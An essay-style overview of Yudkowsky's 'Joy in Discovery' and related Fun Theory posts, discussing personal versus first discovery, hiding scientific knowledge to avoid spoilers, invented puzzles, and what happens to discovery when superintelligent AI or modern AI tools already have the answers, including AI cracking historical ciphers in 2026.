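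Working alone doesn't guarantee the best understanding, though. A solver might use algebra instead, noting that *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so adding the next odd number to a square always gives the next square. That proof is valid, but some people who find it would still learn something from the drawing. And if you only want the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, your friend's formula is enough.

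### Choosing what to work on

Universities mostly pay for contribution. When LessWrong readers reread the essay in 2012, an academic among them suggested that this is why some people find academic careers a little oppressive. To succeed, you have to work on problems that nobody has solved, which may not be the ones you want to know the answer to. The academic advised looking for unsolved problems that you also want to know the answer to. Another reader more cynically advised finding an easy problem that other academics already care about or can be persuaded to care about. The academic replied that you should come to care about it too, and that this is easier than it sounds because most fields have good taste in problems.

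Universities are reasonable to work this way, since the public gains little from paying someone to rediscover calculus. But a person who loves finding things out may not get to do more of it in a research career. Much of what they most want to understand may already be in the library, and they may have to read it in their own time.

Another reader in the discussion saw patents and copyrights as the logical conclusion of the exclusivity clause, because the law can punish you for discovering an idea that someone else discovered first. This is partly right, since you can infringe a patent with something you invented independently. But copyright forbids copying, so independent work doesn't infringe it. And a patent restricts making, using or selling an invention, so you can still work out how it functions and enjoy doing so.

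If you want to discover something that others already know, you have to decide how much help to accept. Nesov's remark on the wiki's discussion page about concepts suggests a compromise, in which someone gives you the concepts and you use them to make the discovery yourself. In the odd-numbers example, a friend could suggest drawing the numbers as dots and let you work out the rest.

In 2019, a LessWrong user tried something similar with a much harder problem, in a post called *Joy in Discovery: Galois theory*. The quadratic formula taught in school solves any equation whose highest power is *x*². The post challenges readers to prove that no formula using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots can solve every equation whose highest power is *x*⁵. Some of these equations are easy to solve. For example, one solution of *x*⁵ = 10 is the fifth root of 10. Niels Henrik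 Abel proved in the 1820s that no such formula works for all of them, and Évariste Galois soon explained which ones can be solved using these operations.

For what they called annoying bureaucratic reasons, the user was taking a course on the subject that was well below their level. While the professor was outlining the course in the first lecture, the user realised how the proof would work, and wrote it down afterwards. They thought other people might like the same chance, so they put the hints in a simple cipher to keep anyone who might enjoy working out the proof from reading a spoiler by accident. The hints name the branches of mathematics involved and some concepts that would be hard to invent from nothing. The user warned that the title had already given something away, and admitted that their own practice had been worth less because the professor had just told them which ideas they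 needed.

At first they were unsure how hard the problem was, but after writing out their solution in more detail and listing what a reader would have to invent, they added a note that it was very hard. Nesov's remark explains why a course makes such a difference. Anyone with a pencil can investigate these equations, but most people who try to prove the theorem without the concepts would never get to the part they could enjoy.

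## Finding things out when a superintelligence has the answers

In *Joy in Discovery*, those who already know the answer are Newton, a next-door neighbour and some very distant aliens, not a superintelligence. But in Fun Theory, Yudkowsky imagines futures in which humans live alongside minds that could solve almost any problem sooner than a human could. Anyone who wanted to be first would have to find a question that such a mind had left unanswered. Mathematics has infinitely many questions, so some theorem would always be left. But proving it would have almost no contribution value, because anyone who wanted a proof could have asked the superintelligence for one.

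First discovery would then effectively be over for humans. Personal discovery could continue, but only if others didn't tell you the answers and you could resist asking. Both are easy when the nearest person who knows is in another galaxy. They are harder when, as the commenter said, a neighbour "can tell you", and a superintelligence would be like a neighbour who knows everything and is always available.

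### Being told and being tempted

On 26 January 2009 Yudkowsky condensed Fun Theory into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for imagining a future people might enjoy living in. His twentieth law is that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out doesn't always help them. He credits it to "Joy in Discovery", but it goes further than that essay, where he argued that what other people know takes nothing away from you. Being told what they know can take something away, because you can't work out what you already know.

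Two of the other laws are about the same problem. In the third, Yudkowsky points out that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and suggests clearing away drudgery to make room for better challenges. In the tenth, he complains about utopias full of neat buttons that do increasingly incomprehensible things for people who could be using their own brains. A superintelligence that answers every question is such a button. Asking it makes sense when you need an answer to get on with something else, because finding it yourself would be drudgery, but it spoils a problem you would have enjoyed solving.

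If Yudkowsky's seventeenth law is right, a superintelligence that answers only when asked could still spoil discovery, even for people who never ask it anything. He thinks that once somebody offers you a way round a problem, solving it feels less real, even if you never accept the offer. He expects someone to reply that people can always say no, and answers that this sounds reassuring to an outside reader but might not be much fun to live with.

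The commenter who lost the taste for adventure games looks up the solutions online instead of refusing them, so that example shows only that people give in, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Other examples count against his stronger claim. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess. Runners don't seem to find a marathon unreal even though they could have taken the bus.

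Chess players and runners have some help, since the rules forbid shortcuts and other people enforce them. Someone trying to explain the tides alone has only willpower to keep from asking for the answer. They need it most after weeks of getting nowhere, and Yudkowsky's most charitable explanation of the joy depends on those weeks.

In the fourteenth law, Yudkowsky suggests two ways to live with vastly superior minds. One is to keep them well away from the field where humans play, and he thinks powerful AIs could probably be neither sentient nor meddlesome. The other is to change people's emotions so that they don't mind being unnecessary. "Joy in Discovery" is a mild attempt at the second, by argument alone.

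### Hiding the textbooks

A week after that essay, on 28 March 2008, Yudkowsky published *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, in which he imagines a world where robed cults deliberately withhold scientific knowledge. Nobody can read the books and journals without a fearsome initiation. You would have to pay $2,000 and attend the sacrifice of an ox before anyone told you about natural selection. This went against his earlier writing, where he had defined science as humanity's publicly accessible knowledge and suggested that future generations would not count a paper behind a paywall as science.

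His reason at this stage was mainly what social psychologists call scarcity, rather than spoilers. People value a thing more when it seems hard to get, and he thought this was especially true of information. To him, this explained why most people don't study science, though they are free to. In "Joy in Discovery" he had treated a similar tendency, effort justification, as one of the less flattering explanations of the joy of discovery, but now he was imagining how to use such tendencies.

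Commenters doubted that secrecy would work. One pointed out that people give Bibles away and the public still values what is in them. Another thought that if physicists hid their knowledge, media studies lecturers would hide theirs too, and physics would be no better off. A third had enjoyed learning Japanese because it felt like infiltrating a secret cult. Anyone can buy a Japanese textbook, so the feeling apparently doesn't require secrecy. Yudkowsky ends up recommending something similar, which is to imagine the robes and masks while you study.

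In the fantasy, initiates might have to put together some of the evidence themselves, alone or with classmates, before telling their "Science Sensei" that they were ready to advance to the next level. Yudkowsky writes that this would be inefficient but fun. He says he isn't seriously proposing to make science secret, at least for the moment, because efficiency is important for now, especially in things like medical research.

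By January 2009, avoiding spoilers had become Yudkowsky's main reason for hiding scientific knowledge. *Eutopia is Scary* argues that a future that is good to live in, which he calls a Eutopia, would shock us. Benjamin Franklin would find parts of our world disgusting and frightening, including some that are improvements on his own. As an experiment, Yudkowsky invented a story setting in which he would feel out of place, adding any arguably good idea that offended him. He got rid of textbooks and made it unacceptable to talk about science in public, just as you don't tell someone on the way to a film whether the hero dies.

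The result appealed to Yudkowsky more than any of his sober proposals, and he started to think that maybe textbooks only take the fun out of science. He did not entirely trust this reaction. He says he had to make a serious effort not to be sucked in by the imaginary world, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying bad arguments.

Later the same day, in *Building Weirdtopia*, he turned the experiment into an exercise in which readers describe a utopia, a dystopia and a *weirdtopia*, an imagined future that is arguably better than the utopia but offends the values they started with. In his utopia of public science, everyone over the age of nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and the public treats great scientists like rock stars. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret "to avoid spoiling the surprises". A stranger might know only extremely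 basic science but would have done revolutionary work in it, just like you. "Too bad you can't compare notes," Yudkowsky adds. Perhaps you could if you had both made the same discoveries, since neither of you would have anything to spoil for the other. But you would first have to find out, without giving anything away, whether the stranger had got as far as you.

Oddly, Yudkowsky praised textbooks in "The Beauty of Settled Science" only four days before he published the essay on secrecy. His remark about efficiency explains most of the difference. People are now dying of diseases that research might cure, and a textbook is the quickest way to learn enough to help. In "Eutopia is Scary" he wonders whether his older, safer visions of the future were good news mainly for people in constant danger of death, and less suited to the everyday life of people who are not so frightened. If a superintelligence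 could do the medical research, nobody would die because some human had not read the textbook. The case for hiding answers would then be strongest once humans could no longer hope to be the first to find them.

Hiding the answers could still reduce the fun. One commenter on "Eutopia is Scary" compared publishing science to making people smarter too quickly. Both spoil problems you might have enjoyed, but both also let you enjoy richer ones. If everyone had to start by rediscovering Newton's laws, many would never get far enough to enjoy quantum mechanics.

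### What secrecy would cost

One commenter on "Joy in Discovery" was "quite alarmed" at the idea of hiding knowledge from people in the future to make their lives more fun. This reader works on problems mostly to stop feeling confused, and would be happy to let others do the work and learn the result from textbooks, so secrecy would not benefit someone like this.

People who want answers could be free to ask for them while people who want puzzles choose not to, but if Yudkowsky is right about shortcuts, each available answer makes the puzzle a little less real even for those who don't ask. One group will therefore have to put up with something. It seems fairer to expect some self-control from people who love puzzles than to keep everyone else confused against their will. A commenter on "Eutopia is Scary" took a harder line, calling any world where you can't choose the safe and comfortable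 option an authoritarian dystopia, however good it is in other ways.

A practising scientist objected to "To Spread Science, Keep It Secret", arguing that science could not survive in secret because researchers rely on their colleagues and on public peer review to find their mistakes. Another commenter gave the example of an important formula that mathematicians went without for some seventy years because Bernhard Riemann never published it. Carl Ludwig Siegel found it in the 1930s in papers Riemann had left from the 1850s.

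For science as it is now, this objection seems decisive. A superintelligence might weaken it by acting as the Science Sensei, telling you whether your solution was right without revealing the answer. You would need such a judge, because a wrong answer can feel as good as a right one. But you would have to trust its judgement without being able to check it, and whoever kept the secrets would have great power over everyone else. In Yudkowsky's fantasy, Eighth Level Physicists show off powers that the public is not allowed to understand. He presents this as good advertising, but it would also give the public good reason to worry about the physicists' power.

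People must still hear about some dangers. A commenter on "Eutopia is Scary" wrote that telling someone where the mines are takes all the fun out of Minesweeper, but that you should certainly tell them if their town is next to an old war zone. The commenter did not want to consult a guide to life constantly, but did want a warning before any decision that would lead to "game over". A society that hid its science could still tell people that a mushroom is poisonous and leave them to work out the chemistry, but somebody would have to know enough to decide which warnings to give.

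Another commenter proposed keeping textbooks but using them like video game walkthroughs, only when you are stuck. This would suit mathematics better than many sciences, because most people don't have the equipment to repeat the experiment that led Ernest Rutherford to propose the atomic nucleus. Yudkowsky replied by asking what would happen if he handed the commenter a walkthrough of the rest of their life and told them not to look at it unless they were stuck. He didn't think people did this in Eutopia.

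The commenter had a good answer. They were already stuck over work and money, so they would look up how to get out of that, read some general advice that seemed safe, and then lock the walkthrough in a safe deposit box. They would consider it cheating to look up winning lottery numbers, but they might search for "cure for cancer" because they thought some things were worth a little cheating.

The safe deposit box is a sensible compromise because going to the bank every time a puzzle frustrates you is too much trouble, but you can still go if the answer really matters. Yudkowsky suggests something similar in his nineteenth law: the more dangerous an option is, the harder its lock should be to open. The simple cipher that hid the hints in the 2019 post on Galois theory was a very easy lock of this kind.

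A commenter on "Building Weirdtopia" described a society where people exchange knowledge freely and respect you as much for working out something widely known as for being the first to discover it. This is closer to "Joy in Discovery" than Yudkowsky's own weirdtopia is, because it removes the exclusivity requirement without restricting access to knowledge. But nobody could easily tell whether you had worked something out or looked it up.

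### Invented mysteries

One commenter on "Eutopia is Scary" asked why we shouldn't invent new worlds with new science to explore, instead of hiding the science we have. Players of the online game World of Warcraft already apply scientific methods to it, which they call "theorycraft", and some enjoy this as much as the game itself. People who break codes for fun also make up puzzles for each other. Early in 2026, Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, reported on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), that another enthusiast, Matthew Brown, had solved a challenge Tomokiyo had set. Brown worked on it even though Tomokiyo already knew the answer, searching for long words that might fit and then extending the fragments by hand.

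The commenter who suggested invented worlds suspected that exploring the real one was special, but only if nobody had already explored it and then hidden the answers to make a game, which would turn a natural challenge into an artificial one. By the argument of "Joy in Discovery", hiding the answers should make no difference, because you are just as ignorant either way. Even if someone has hidden the answer, working out why the tides rise twice a day teaches you about the real world rather than an invented one. But invented worlds don't require anyone to hide useful knowledge, and people can keep making more of them. That could matter in a very long life, since each person can discover the cause of the tides only once.

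The philosopher Bernard Suits considers a similar case in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue about games. He imagines a utopia where machines supply everything people want and everything there is to know is already known. One inhabitant, William Seeker, wants to go on seeking truth anyway. He could get his answers from the computers but chooses not to, much as someone doing a crossword doesn't look at the printed solution. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", so Seeker is playing a game. Suits thinks games are what would make life in such a utopia worth living, so he doesn't mean this as an insult.

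At the end of the book, however, the Grasshopper has a vision in which Seeker and others like him can't stand the thought that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that long-solved problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the computers. People in Yudkowsky's weirdtopia also put the answers out of reach, but they admit that they are doing it for fun. If Suits is right about how people would react, they may find it hard to live with that admission. Someone who can enjoy a problem only if the world needs it solved is looking for contribution value, which hiding the textbooks would not provide.

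Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what would be left for people to do in a "solved world", where machines could do every useful job better. One possibility he discusses is artificial purpose, in which you adopt a goal that gives you a reason to make an effort, and the goal can require that you reach it yourself. If your goal is to work out unaided why the stars shine, a machine could tell you the answer, but it could not achieve the goal for you. Bostrom is less hopeful about a continuing supply of great discoveries, because a civilisation may find the most fundamental truths early and have mostly details left. Personal discovery makes the supply last longer, because everyone is born knowing none of these truths, but anyone who lives long enough could still run short.

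Amateur codebreakers ran into some of these problems in the autumn of 2026. Tomokiyo told the news agency AFP that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). He was excited to see the answers but had mixed feelings because AI seemed to have found them so easily, and a fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Carter Church, an AI engineer, used an OpenAI model to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. He needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking, yet he felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement." Church made a new discovery with little of the struggle that Yudkowsky thinks makes discovery worthwhile. The codebreaker who felt useless could still have the struggle by working on a solved cipher without reading the solution,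 but historians would already have the answer. Tomokiyo thinks a few tough ciphers may remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with.
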